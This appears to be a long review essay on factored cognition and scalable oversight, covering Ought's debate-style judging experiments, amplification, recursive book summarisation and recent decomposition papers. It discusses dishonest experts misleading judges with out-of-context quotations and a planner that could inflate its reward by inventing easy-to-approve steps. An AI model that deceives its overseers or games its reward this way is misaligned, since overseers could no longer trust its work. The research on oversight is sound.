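Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, thought that useful trees might need to be vastly larger than anything people had tried. If each worker asks two subquestions, a hundred rounds of amplification approximate a tree of about 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or roughly 10³⁰. Relay had fewer turns in total than the 341 needed to fill a tree with four subtasks per question and four levels below the root. Shah suspected that a very large tree would not reason as a person does. For example, it might try far more approaches than any individual would have time to consider.

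Nobody could hire so many people, so Ought planned to have software repeat steps that people had already taken. Its engineer Derek Elkins built a prototype that stored a person's actions and reused them when the same situation recurred. He tested it on the lambda calculus, a minimal formal language that can express any computation. After a person had worked through two short expressions, the software could evaluate every later one without help. This shows that a few human decisions can determine how to work through a tree of questions of any size, at least when the questions follow exact rules. Questions about a character's motives or the merits of a transport system rarely recur in the same form.

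Wentworth objected that organisations seem to get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend a failed idea by saying it might work at a much larger scale. He also thought size could create a new problem. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next worker may pass it on, whether or not it is true. A very large tree would produce many such messages, and the most persuasive would travel furthest, even if everyone was trying to help.

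Shah accepted that a group's size is a reason for optimism only if the group does at least slightly better than one of its members under the same time limit. He expected that it would, partly because copies of one model have to work out their methods only once, whereas every person in a human organisation has to learn them. He thought relay players might have done much better with a method designed in advance. Wentworth agreed that this was a real difference, but said that if the case for splitting depends on it, researchers should make it a high priority to test this with people.

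Relay could not have settled their disagreement, because both would have predicted its result. Before anyone had played, Shah wrote that one of the harder problems would probably take more than fifty times as long in ten-minute turns, or over 250 hours of work. He thought the players would never solve it unless one of them could solve it alone in a single turn. He has also accepted that amplification might work with models even if no group of people ever solves a hard textbook exercise this way. If he is right, failures in small human experiments are weak evidence about large trees, but the case for large trees then needs other evidence.

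The claim about small groups is much easier to test. The test requires comparing how well one person does in ten minutes, alone and with a few equally limited helpers. Neither the Mosaic sessions nor Relay did this, since both compared a divided group with someone free to work on the whole problem. Ought's later experiments, run after it had switched from producing answers to checking arguments, did compare trees of different depths with a single limited judge.

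## Could people pick out the right answer by checking an argument piece by piece?

In March 2019 Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and began asking them to compare answers that other people had written. For example, instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, a participant might have had to say whether "dog" or "cat" was the better answer to that request.

The switch let Ought use answers that experts could already give. People then had to check answers rather than produce them, which is often easier, and their work yielded comparisons that could be used to train a model. Ought had also moved in this direction because the trees were enormous. Oracles, informed people who could answer whole branches themselves, would shorten a tree. Ought also considered adding adversaries, who would choose which branches the group had to work through and would win if they found one where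 splitting failed. A group with both oracles and adversaries is already close to factored evaluation.

### A judge, an honest expert and a liar

Ought's main experiment that year was a game about album reviews from Pitchfork, a music website. The judge had to decide what the reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review. Two experts who could read the whole review each proposed an answer. One was honest, while the other tried to make the judge accept a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask the experts up to six questions before choosing.

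The malicious expert could answer those questions falsely too, so each question started a new round. In that round, a different judge chose between two answers to the question and could ask further questions about them. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything. Neither expert could invent a quotation or misstate where in the review it came from, so the judges had one kind of evidence they could trust.

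Stuhlmüller walked through a similar game in a talk in June 2019. The text was the Wikipedia article on Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of pykrete, a mixture of wood pulp and ice. One expert said the plan had fundamental problems, and the other said it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. Someone who has never heard of the project can't choose between these answers. But the judge can ask for the best argument on one side, and the reply might be that the television programme *MythBusters* proved that a pykrete boat is possible. Another judge then considers how strong that argument is, and a third considers whether the programme's makers thought the method would work at full size. The experts answer this last question with two quotations, one about pykrete being bulletproof and the other about the makers building a small boat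 but doubting that anyone could build an aircraft carrier. The choice is then easy, even for a judge who knows nothing else about the plan.

In training, a language model would write both answers, and the judge's choice would determine the reward. In the game, the malicious expert earned a reward for fooling the judge, but the organisers only asked the honest expert to be accurate and helpful. Stuhlmüller said that they relied on participants to do the right thing. The experiment could therefore show whether judges recognise an honest answer, but not whether rewarding experts for winning would make them honest.

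By October 2019, more than 60 people were spending a total of over 150 hours a week on the experiments. Ought reported that month that it had not yet shown factored evaluation to work reliably on reading comprehension, and it gave no success rate.

Part of the difficulty was that nobody knew which questions a judge should ask. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as players tried to win. Players developed tactics, but many suited only music reviews or the rules of this game. Ought's staff also found it hard to think of good strategies, and concluded that a few people needed to concentrate on the problem, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic.

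Several participants and researchers proposed general methods. One was to split each answer into claims and ask for evidence for each one. Another was to make the experts state how likely each answer was to be better and which parts might mislead. Christiano and William Saunders, a researcher at Ought, suggested always asking the experts what procedure the judge should use, and then following it. This addresses finding the right question, but the malicious expert can also recommend a procedure, so the judge still has to choose between the two. Saunders also proposed that the experts set out a complete argument for each answer at the start, in a standard format, so that judges only had to check it. Ought considered none of these methods sufficient by itself.

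Checking also produced very large trees, although Ought had switched to it partly to avoid them. In one extreme case, a game ran for more than two months without a decision on the main question. By then the judges had asked 42 subquestions, and 22 participants had worked on 195 assignments. Researchers can't tell from an unfinished tree whether a strategy leads judges to the right answer.

Ought tried to fix this with a version of the game called Most Interesting Branch. The two experts agree on a single path to explore and accept each other's answers everywhere else in the tree. As in debate, the judges then only have to work through that path. But a false answer on an unexplored branch goes unchallenged, so the honest expert has to know where the other side's case is weakest and steer the game there.

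Participants also made ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a question. One mistake could let the malicious expert win, however good the strategy was. Ought therefore began looking at ensembling, which means giving the same subtask to several people and combining their answers, for instance by a vote. It also decided to design strategies itself and test them on small trees before trying larger ones.

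### One step of a film review at a time

The film-review experiment, which Ought published in January 2020, followed this plan. An expert wrote out the whole argument beforehand, so the judges did not have to think of questions and only had to say how convincing each step was. The experiment also differed from debate as Irving and colleagues had described it, because no judge saw all of the argument they were judging, whereas a debate judge usually sees the entire exchange before deciding.

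An expert read a randomly chosen review, wrote a true or false claim about it, and made the best case for the claim whether or not it was true. The rival expert could reply only with quotations, for example to show that the first expert had taken a quotation out of context.

Ought prepared three versions of each argument. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert divided the case into subclaims, each with its own quotations, and each judgment covered a single step. Depth-2 trees averaged about four steps.

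The experts wrote 51 trees. Ought analysed the 49 in which at least four people had judged every step. Of these trees, 24 had true claims and 25 had false ones. Participants made 2,722 judgments, each with a short written explanation.

To turn these judgments into a verdict, Ought had to choose a percentile and a threshold. The percentile determined which judges' ratings counted most when they disagreed. If four judges rate a step at 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, the 25th percentile is 17.5%, close to the ratings of the more sceptical judges. A step passed only if its figure exceeded the threshold. Under the weakest-link rule, the main claim passed only if every step did.

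Ought measured precision (the share of accepted claims that were true), recall (the share of true claims that the judges accepted), and accuracy (the share of all verdicts that were correct).

| Depth | What one judge saw | Judgments | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The claim alone | 826 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| 1 | The claim, with quotations for and against it | 344 | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
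| 2 | One step of a longer argument, with rebuttals | 1,552 | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

The published counts of right and wrong verdicts total 49 trees at depth 2 and 51 at both depth 0 and depth 1, so the rows do not cover exactly the same trees. The two extra trees make little difference to the percentages.

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51, so 0.69 is a moderate improvement. Precision at depth 2 was high because the procedure accepted only 11 of the 49 claims, 10 of which were true. It rejected the other 14 true claims. That might be a reasonable tradeoff for an overseer who mainly wants to avoid approving false work, provided the precision holds up on new claims.

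### How much of the result came from the settings

There is good reason to doubt that it would. Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth after seeing the data, looking for the settings that accepted the most true claims while keeping precision above 80%. In the depth-0 row, the judges had no evidence, yet settings chosen this way produced an accuracy of 0.55 and a perfect precision, the latter based on two accepted claims.

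The chosen settings also amount to quite different rules. At depth 1, the 30th percentile had to exceed 69%, so most judges had to find the claim fairly likely. At depth 2, the 1st percentile had to exceed 23%. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is barely above the lowest judgment, so a single very sceptical judge could make the whole argument fail. The verdict also depended on how many people judged each step, which Ought had not kept constant, because every additional judge was another chance of a very low rating.

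Other settings gave noticeably worse results for the same depth-2 judgments:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The middle row looks like a threshold someone might have chosen beforehand, and four in ten of the claims accepted at that threshold were false. Ought did set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but thought the new experiment was too different for the comparison to be useful.

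The comparison between depths 1 and 2 matters most for factored cognition, because it tests a divided argument against one that a single limited judge can take in. The experiment found no clear difference between the two. Judges accepted 11 claims at each depth, of which 9 were true at depth 1 and 10 were true at depth 2. The depth 2 arguments took four and a half times as many judgments.

If anything, the design favoured depth 2. Ought told the experts to choose claims that a depth-2 tree would support best. Judges who rated a main claim at depth 2 could see up to 400 characters of subclaims and 200 of rebuttals, whereas depth-1 judges saw 200 of each. Some of the extra characters were standard wording that carried no information, but the longer text still makes it harder to attribute any advantage to the splitting. However, the two depths may be too similar for a difference to appear in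 49 trees.

### Why the judges disagreed

People disagreed widely about the same step, even with the same few quotations in front of them. Ought had expected only occasional mistakes, which combining several people's ratings would correct. People also tended to believe what they read. For most steps the average rating was above 50%, including steps that supported claims the experts had written to be false. Averaging the ratings would therefore have accepted more false claims, so the more cautious settings relied on the more sceptical judges.

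The judgments did contain some information about which claims were true. For the weakest step in each tree, Ought took the 25th percentile of the judges' ratings. It fell below 25% in nine trees with false claims and only one with a true claim. So judges often found a bad step when an argument had a conspicuous one, but in the other 16 false arguments, no step looked that bad. Some true claims convinced nearly everyone, but no false claim struck nearly everyone as false.

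Disagreement on this scale is a particular problem for the weakest-link rule. Suppose judges correctly pass a valid step nine times out of ten, and their mistakes on different steps are unrelated. An argument with four valid steps then passes about 66% of the time, one with ten steps 35%, and one with fifty steps less than 1%. Lowering the threshold would pass more true arguments, but also more bad steps. Ought hoped to eventually use trees of depth 5 on whole collections of books, which would require much more reliable judgments of each step than it obtained here.

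Part of the variation may have come from the task. Ought suspected that its instructions were unclear and suggested starting with simpler arguments, such as ones about arithmetic. Judges would presumably agree more about arithmetic, but the questions that call for human judgement are more like the ones about films. A method that needs near-perfect agreement would be of limited use for those questions.

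### The film that was banned in China

Ought examined individual errors using the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that judges had accepted, although the precision and accuracy it reported for those settings imply eight. In eight of the nine cases, judges had failed to notice that evidence for part of the claim was missing.

One of these claims was that the reviewer was glad that a film's political statement had reached audiences around the world despite a ban in China. The expert supported it with four subclaims, which in simplified form were:

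- The reviewer stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
- The reviewer stresses the film's criticism of Chinese Communism.
- The reviewer describes how politically charged the film's reception was.
- The reviewer is excited that the film is spreading despite the ban.

All four subclaims could be true and the main claim still false. They seem to establish it because they mention the politics, the ban and the reviewer's excitement, but none of them gives the reason for the excitement. The reviewer was in fact pleased that people would see the film's artistic treatment of history.

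Checking the subclaims more carefully would not have exposed this mistake, because it lay in the step that combined them. There, a judge had to notice that nothing connected the politics to the excitement. The judge had not read the review and had no particular reason to suspect another explanation. More judges would help only if some of them noticed the gap, and here they overlooked it.

The rival expert had read the review and could see that the argument left something out, but rebuttals had to be quotations. The review was unlikely to contain a suitable one, because a reviewer who admires a film's artistry is unlikely to add that its politics are not the reason to see it. Ought proposed letting the rival make claims as well, each with its own evidence and open to rebuttal. The rival could then point out that no subclaim covers what pleased the reviewer. This seems a sensible repair, although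 Ought had not tried it. It would also make the trees larger and give a dishonest rival a new way to confuse judges about sound arguments.

Another false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The expert quoted the reviewer calling them "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, and several remarks in the review made this clear, including one that a member of the group had graduated from college. But no short passage put the quotations in context.

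Ought described the pattern with probabilities. Someone who has seen only the quotation gives the false claim a probability above 0.6, while someone who has read the full review gives it a probability below 0.1. The rival has to close this gap with an extract of at most 200 characters from the review. Sometimes 300 would have been enough. In other cases the necessary context was scattered over a review of 5,000 characters, and ironic or figurative quotations seemed to be meant literally.

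Experts could therefore mislead judges without breaking the rule against fake quotations, by using genuine quotations and choosing what to leave out.

Ought also found that eight of the nine accepted false claims involved steps that were too complicated. Judges had to weigh evidence against rebuttals or consider exactly what a phrase implied, whereas factored cognition calls for small, easy tasks. Ought's answer was to divide these steps further. That might make each one easier, but under the weakest-link rule it would also create more chances to reject a sound argument.

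### True claims that did not survive

With the same settings, the judges rejected 12 true claims. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed to eight of these rejections. Some experts chose weak quotations, phrased a claim ambiguously, or wrote a subclaim more specific than the evidence allowed. In five cases it was unclear whether the main claim was true. Ought could reduce such errors by having several people check each claim and argument before judges saw them.

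In six cases the evidence was ambiguous or too indirect to fit into a small tree. One review, for example, contained a long paragraph about a woman who puts up with one piece of rudeness after another until she snaps. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the film is good, but no single sentence gives much evidence of its quality. Similarly, a review might describe scenes for two paragraphs to show that a film is avant-garde without using the word.

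Ought expected larger trees to help by leaving room to discuss such nuances. That may work if someone can explain how the sentences produce their effect and support each part of the explanation. But if readers get the impression only from the paragraph as a whole, an expert has to describe that impression to judges who can't check it. The objection about understanding in a single mind then applies even to one paragraph. The experiment's trees were too small to show whether more depth overcomes it.

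### What Ought left untested

All these results came from claims that were fairly easy to connect to the text. Ought's staff had written both the claims and the arguments, knowing what the experiment was for. The experts may have been less skilled at defending false claims than true ones. If so, judges might have been responding to clumsy arguments, and a more skilful liar would have fooled them more often. Many judges also worked on several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and discarded the judgments of people who said it had influenced them.

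A follow-up could have addressed most of these problems. Ought wanted to select the claims independently of the arguments, decide on the analysis in advance and use deeper trees.

Evans (2020) announced the results on LessWrong, a discussion site, in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. The researcher Wei Dai later asked whether this had been the final update. Dai thought the experiments inconclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-up, and what that implied about using factored cognition to align AI, but nobody replied there.

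Ought finished its factored-evaluation experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, at first a tool for forecasting questions that depend on human judgement (Ought, 2020). *Judgmental forecasting today*, Ought's post from October 2020, explains that human work was too expensive for the scale it had in mind. Ought planned for language models to suggest more and more of the reasoning while users checked the parts, and it still listed factored evaluation among approaches that were "yet unproven". In his 2019 talk, Stuhlmüller had hoped for relatively conclusive evidence within about a year, at least for some kinds of question.

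In August 2022, Ought told readers online that choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing how to split it. When an experiment failed, the researchers often could not tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have tested it more fairly. Their findings had seemed brittle and unlikely to carry over to real use. Building a product gave them specific tasks, such as finding out whether a medical study had used a placebo, and by then language models could do some of the work that Ought had once paid people to do.

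## Can human judgements of small pieces train a model to do the whole?

Ought's two-level arguments about film reviews took more than 30 judgements per claim. People might make that many judgements for an important decision, but not for every answer a chatbot gives. A model trained on a limited number of split questions can then answer new ones without people. This helps only if the model can apply what it learns from the pieces to whole tasks that nobody has judged.

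### The 2018 amplification experiment

Christiano and colleagues tried this in 2018, using amplification to produce the training answers. Their system contains two models. The assistant is the model they ultimately want, and it learns to answer whole questions. The predictor learns to imitate the person who splits questions and combines the replies. Training consists of four processes that run side by side:

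1. The person takes a question, puts a series of subquestions to the assistant, and combines the replies into an answer. The system records every step.
2. The predictor trains on these records, learning to choose subquestions and combine replies as the person does.
3. The predictor takes over the person's role and, with the assistant's help, answers many more questions.
4. The assistant trains to give those answers directly, without asking subquestions.

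The person therefore only has to show how to split questions and combine replies, which should take far fewer examples than teaching the whole task. But the person has to keep doing this throughout training, because the assistant's replies change and the predictor needs fresh examples of how the person handles them.

The researchers tested the system on five kinds of puzzle with exact answers. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new position, and the question is where an item will be after as many as 63 moves. To find its position after 20 moves, the splitter asks where it is after 10, then where an item starting there would be after 10 more. Each question about ten moves becomes two questions about five. The splitting continues until a question covers a single move, which the system looks up in the data, so the answers to these smallest questions are always correct.

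In another puzzle, finding the shortest path through a network, the subquestions were not always smaller than the original. To choose the first step, the splitter asked the assistant for its current best guess and compared that with a second candidate, sometimes picked at random. It kept whichever the assistant estimated to be closer to the destination. Each comparison improved the guess only slightly, but the assistant then trained on the improved guesses, so it began the next round with better ones.

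Christiano and colleagues compared amplification with ordinary supervised learning, which trains a model on questions paired with correct answers. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the same puzzles almost as quickly and consulted the splitter between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle, but used about twice as much computation per question. An expert would therefore have to supply far less, although the assistant still trained on a huge number of answers, which the two models had produced themselves.

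However, a short program did the splitting instead of a human expert. The experiment therefore shows that the training can work without anyone supplying correct answers to the whole questions, provided the splits are sound. It doesn't show that people can split interesting questions, or that a model can learn from splits as inconsistent as people's would be. In the puzzle with 64 items, correct replies always combine into a correct answer, which isn't true of the subclaims about the film banned in China.

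The researchers could also choose training questions that covered every subquestion the splitter might ask. That would be much harder for a question like which of two transport systems to build. An assistant trained only to compare whole designs would be little help with a subquestion about the cost of tunnels.

### Judging summaries without reading the book

Three years later, OpenAI added people to the process. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained the language model GPT-3 to summarise novels, using books that averaged more than 100,000 words. GPT-3 could take in only 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, or roughly 1,500 words.

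A program cut each book into about 200 passages of around 600 tokens, and the model summarised each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined neighbouring summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarised each group, which left about 20 summaries for the book. It usually took two more rounds of joining and summarising to reach a single summary of the whole book. The model also received summaries of earlier text to help it follow the story. It did the same kind of job at every level, and nobody had to think of subquestions.

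The paid workers who trained the model, called labellers, handled one step at a time. At the lowest level, they read a passage of the book, then either wrote a summary or chose the better of two. At higher levels, they read a set of summaries instead, and were told to judge the new summary against those, not against the book.

Reading a passage took about two and a half minutes, writing a summary took another four, and comparing two summaries took one and a half. Reading a whole book took more than 12 hours on average, and summarising it took over an hour more. Wu and colleagues estimated that the time needed for 100,000 of these small tasks would have been enough for at most 2,000 whole books.

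The model first learned to imitate summaries written by the labellers. The labellers then compared pairs of the model's summaries, and reinforcement learning used these comparisons to train it further, as in RLHF. Each summarising step was rewarded separately, so the model got no extra reward for a passage summary that later helped to produce a good summary of the book.

On opening passages, a smaller model trained on 10,000 written summaries and 10,000 comparisons clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries, even though a comparison took only about a third as long to collect as a written summary. This supports one of Ought's reasons for switching to comparisons.

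Some models were trained only on the opening of each book (the first 10 to 13 passages and the step that combined them), yet they summarised whole books about as well as models trained at every level. It probably helped that all the steps were so similar. A question about transport would need cost estimates at one level and value judgements at another, and practice at one might not help much with the other.

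### How mistakes moved up the tree

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books from 2020, which were too recent to be in the model's training data. Two labellers read and summarised each book, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, and just over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries got the same scores, but on average they were much better than the model's.

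The ratings for whole books were also well below those for any single step. A passage in *Pride and Prejudice* shows one way this can happen. A man asks the main character for her hand, meaning for a dance, but this is clear only from the rest of the chapter. Working from the passage alone, the model wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller at the next level would see a marriage proposal in the text and might well mark down a summary that left it out, so the procedure could then reward the model for keeping the mistake.

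Wu and colleagues would have preferred to let labellers consult the original book, using the lower-level summaries as a guide. They did not because GPT-3 could take only a short input and the change would have made the labellers' job harder.

Many of the summaries also read like lists of events, and one summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* never mentioned that he became president. The model often confused characters. Wu and colleagues also worried that the summaries would miss a slow build-up of love or resentment, because each detail is too minor to include in a chapter summary even though together the details are a main theme of the book.

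Part of the loss seems to have come from the model not knowing what mattered. In a small test, Wu and colleagues checked whether the final summaries answered 100 questions about books and films. Ordinary summaries gave correct answers to 10. When the model saw the question at every step and could keep whatever was relevant to it, the summaries gave correct answers to 29. But the model had to process the whole book again for each question. The gain also came from telling every worker the overall aim, which factored cognition is supposed to do without.

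More training at the upper levels did not fix these problems, and the last large model trained on whole trees was noticeably worse than the one before. Wu and colleagues couldn't fully explain this, but they found that labellers agreed with each other less when working from incoherent summaries. Human judgement was therefore least reliable near the top of the tree, where the model most needed correcting.

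### What changed once models could read whole books

The largest models can now read an ordinary novel in one go, so a developer who wants a summary no longer has to split it up. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) includes a comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model that takes in a million tokens, almost 500 times GPT-3's limit. Such a model can process the request for the heroine's hand together with the rest of the chapter.

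Labellers still need around 12 hours to read the book, and they can't easily tell whether a fluent summary is accurate unless they do. The reason for splitting this task is now oversight, so a developer might split only the checking. A model could write its summary from the whole book, and people or other models could divide up the work of checking it.

### Correct parts, wrong training answers

The closest recent test of amplification uses language models but no people. Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Self-Improvement*, had models answer the parts of a problem, combined the answers, and trained the models to give the combined answer directly. They then repeated this with longer problems. In one test, a small model learned to write chains of text-processing commands. It could already write the commands for "output the first five lines" and "sort in descending order", and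 a program joined the two into a training example.

The model trained on chains of two, three and four commands, and then averaged 88% accuracy on chains of two to six. A model trained on its own attempts at whole chains made little progress. The first model's accuracy was only 46% on chains made entirely of commands that it knew but had never seen in a chain.

Shin and colleagues also worked out when a combined answer is worth training on. Let ε be the probability that at least one part is wrong, and ξ the probability that the combined answer would be wrong even with every part correct. The probability ρ that a combined answer is wrong then satisfies

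ρ ≤ ε + ξ.

If ε + ξ is smaller than the model's error rate when it answers whole problems directly, the combined answers are better training material than its direct answers. They don't have to be very accurate. A two-billion-parameter model improved by training on its first combined answers to questions that required several facts, even though only 45% of those answers were correct.

Errors in the parts can nevertheless severely limit training. Shin and colleagues trained small models to find routes through a series of connected rooms. After the same twelve rounds, a model that started out crossing a single room 99.4% of the time averaged 80.9% accuracy on 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% averaged only 19.4%.

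The second kind of error is harder to notice, because every part looks right. Suppose a program adds long numbers by splitting them into two-digit blocks, adding each pair of blocks, and writing the results side by side. It correctly combines 11 + 22 = 33 and 33 + 44 = 77 into 1133 + 2244 = 3377. But it combines 11 + 22 = 33 and 60 + 45 = 105 into 1160 + 2245 = 33105. Both small sums are correct, but the program didn't carry the 1 from 105 into the block to its left, which would have given the right answer, 3405.

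Models trained on such answers improved at first and then got worse. Leaving out every sum with a carry between blocks restored the improvement, and the models even learned to handle those carries. The researchers could leave out the right sums because they knew exactly where the rule fails, but nobody has a list of the ways in which true statements about a film review can lead to a false conclusion.

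### Training a model to choose the split

In all these experiments, someone supplied the method of splitting. For many problems, finding a useful split may be most of the work, so several recent projects train models to find one. In *Recursive Language Models*, models inspect a long input and hand parts of it to further model calls. They often recover from a bad first split, but the first split still affects the final result, which is one reason to train models to split well.

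*Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a splitter by rewarding it when its subquestions help another model reach an answer already known to be correct. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) also judges the reasoning itself, because bad reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. One model writes out its reasoning, and a second model, which stays fixed during training, turns it into an answer. The first model is rewarded for the quality of its reasoning and for how much that reasoning improves the second model's results.

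Models can evidently learn to delegate. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), training a 27-billion-parameter model on examples of good delegation raised its average score by 12.4 points. Reinforcement learning raised it by 6.8. But methods that rely on known answers don't solve the oversight problem.

The subtasks a model invents usually can't be checked, even when its final answer can. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) trains one model to split a problem, solve the parts, and write the criteria for marking them. An outside judge helps only to train the model to write criteria, and the model's own marks then guide the rest of its training. Using the model's marks worked better than using the judge's marks directly. It also reduces outside supervision, which helps if supervision is expensive but is a concern if the aim is to keep people in control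 of what the model learns.

To keep human judgement in the process, Mai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a highly capable planner split a task into pieces that a model of roughly human ability can solve and judge. Developers keep retraining this judge on human feedback so that it follows people's values as they change. The planner puts the pieces together, and a separate program checks whether the finished solution is correct. The planner's reward is the correctness score plus the sum of the judge's scores for the pieces.

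The proposal assumes that a trustworthy judge and an automatic check of the whole already exist. Also, if every approved piece adds to the total reward, a planner can increase its reward by inventing extra pieces that are easy to approve.

### Acceptable steps that make an unacceptable whole

Nothing in this scheme checks whether the whole solution is acceptable. Mai and colleagues rely on part-to-whole generalisation, the hypothesis that a model trained to produce acceptable parts will also combine them acceptably. They say that researchers need to test this.

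In their restaurant example, a bad program books every place that any guest mentions before looking for one that suits everybody. If six guests each name one shared favourite and three places that nobody else names, the group could have 19 reservations. The judge still approves each step. If the correctness check tests only whether the group has a table somewhere everyone likes, the program passes that too, and the planner receives its full reward.

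Mai and colleagues suggest limiting how a planner can combine steps. The bad program in their example loops through the guests and, for each guest, through the restaurants. Forbidding nested loops would rule it out, but a program could still collect all the names in one loop and book them all in a second. They also suggest giving the judge a short summary of the whole solution. A summary that mentioned 19 bookings would expose the problem, but the judge would have to trust that the summary left out nothing important.

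There is some evidence on the related question of whether *ability* carries over from parts to wholes. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) trained some models on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, and others on sequences, such as inserting a number, deleting another and then inserting a third. Models trained on single operations often got better at those operations but did not reliably improve at sequences, while models trained on sequences improved at both. The gap was widest on tasks where the results of separate lines of work had to be combined at the end, as they are in a decomposition tree.

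A bound from He and colleagues explains part of this. If a model makes errors on single operations at a rate ε, its chance of failing a longer task is at most *C*ε, where *C* measures how well the practice covers the situations that arise in the longer task. *C* is at least the number of steps. For 20 steps and an error rate of 1%, the upper bound on the chance of failure is therefore at least 20%, and it is higher if the task leads to situations that were rare during practice. When a task branches, even perfect accuracy on single operations gives no guarantee for the whole task, because the model also faces choices that no single operation contains.

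A test with chess positions gave a starker result. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (2026) trained a model to convert a compact notation into a diagram of the board, to reason about diagrams, and to convert diagrams back into the notation. That model got the complete sequence exactly right 0.3% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a model trained on the complete sequence.

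These results aren't direct evidence against amplification, which trains a model on combined answers to whole questions. They are more troubling for Mai and colleagues' proposal, because its judge scores only the parts. But learning what people find acceptable may differ from learning to edit a list. A language model has probably been trained on enough text about restaurants to predict that nobody wants 19 bookings, and the judge's approvals might be enough to make its output reflect this.

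Mai and colleagues suggest testing this by sandwiching, with non-experts giving feedback on the parts of specialist tasks that carry some risk. Their project page, *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, gives part-to-whole generalisation as a central question but lists only the 2025 paper and a talk as outputs.

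## What changes when language models do the small tasks?

People were slow at factored cognition. One of Ought's games about album reviews ran for more than two months without a verdict. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that sorts a list of words into categories by making about 18,900 model calls in 44 minutes, roughly seven a second. At that rate, the five-level tree of 1,365 tasks would take about three minutes, compared with 228 hours of work for people. The comparison favours the model, because in most of those calls it only had to decide whether one item belonged in one category. But even if the calls took a hundred times as long, the tree would take less than six hours.

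Models don't get tired or leave. Many Relay players left before they had learned to prepare the next person's turn. Finding replacements also takes time. In one crowdsourcing system where workers hired other workers, finding someone took a median of 14 minutes with light screening and 15 hours with thorough screening. A program can start another model call immediately, with the same instructions as the last one.

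That makes it much easier to set shared rules, such as how to use a time budget, but not to ensure they are followed. Crowd workers sometimes rush because they earn money for each finished task. A model has no such motive, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that models can ignore large parts of long instructions, and people also do worse when instructions are long and complicated. If a developer adds a rule for every problem, the model may therefore follow fewer of the rules.

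The developer also controls what each worker sees. In the film-review experiment, some people saw several steps of the same argument, whereas a model call receives only the text that the program gives it and retains nothing from other calls. However, the model may have learned about the text in training, as it might with a famous review that a human worker hasn't read. Experiments that depend on the judge not knowing the text therefore need texts that are newer than the model's training data.

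With language models, a developer can change one instruction and rerun the whole tree. People remember their first attempt, so Ought would have needed new participants for a fair comparison. Models can give different answers to the same input, but the developer can run each version many times and compare the averages.

### Copies that make the same mistake

Ensembling, which Ought had hoped would correct individual mistakes, works less well with copies of one model, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose five judges are each right 80% of the time. A majority vote is right about 94% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated, but only 80% of the time if they all fail on the same questions, and adding more judges who fail on those questions would not help.

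Different people bring different knowledge without anyone arranging it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had to vary the instructions to get varied answers from a model, and they doubt that this can match the variety of a crowd, though they did not test it systematically. Agreement between copies of a model is weaker evidence than agreement between people who think differently, although people can also share a mistake, as the judges did with the film banned in China.

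Small changes in wording can also change a model's answers. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe Ought's work on programs that answer questions about scientific papers. They found that a model did better on some subtasks when they presented them as exercises from a nonexistent textbook. Crowd workers are sensitive to wording too, though they would probably not need this framing. In a large tree, hundreds of calls may use the same instruction, so one badly chosen phrase can worsen the answers across a whole level.

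A model may also invent details that its extract leaves out. Reppert and colleagues asked a model whether the participants in a trial had kept to their treatment, and it answered that they had. In fact, one man had dropped out because he had trouble complying. Invented details are particularly harmful in a tree because the worker who receives the answer usually can't see the text it came from.

### From GPT-2 to recipes

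Ought began automating its participants' work while the human experiments were still going on. By October 2019, it had trained the language model GPT-2 on the Complex Web Questions dataset. A typical question is which of the schools Ernest Rutherford attended was founded last. The system split each question into subquestions, looked up the answers on Google rather than relying on GPT-2 to supply them, and combined the results. It answered about 30% of the questions correctly.

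Ought also tried questions that call for an estimate, such as how many cells are in an adult frog of a certain tiny species. A person might split this into finding the volume of the frog and the volume of one of its cells, then dividing the first by the second. GPT-2's steps exactly matched the human ones 15% of the time, and it could learn from the examples only when they were in a rigid format. Requiring an exact match is strict, since a different split may be just as good, but Ought considered both results weak evidence.

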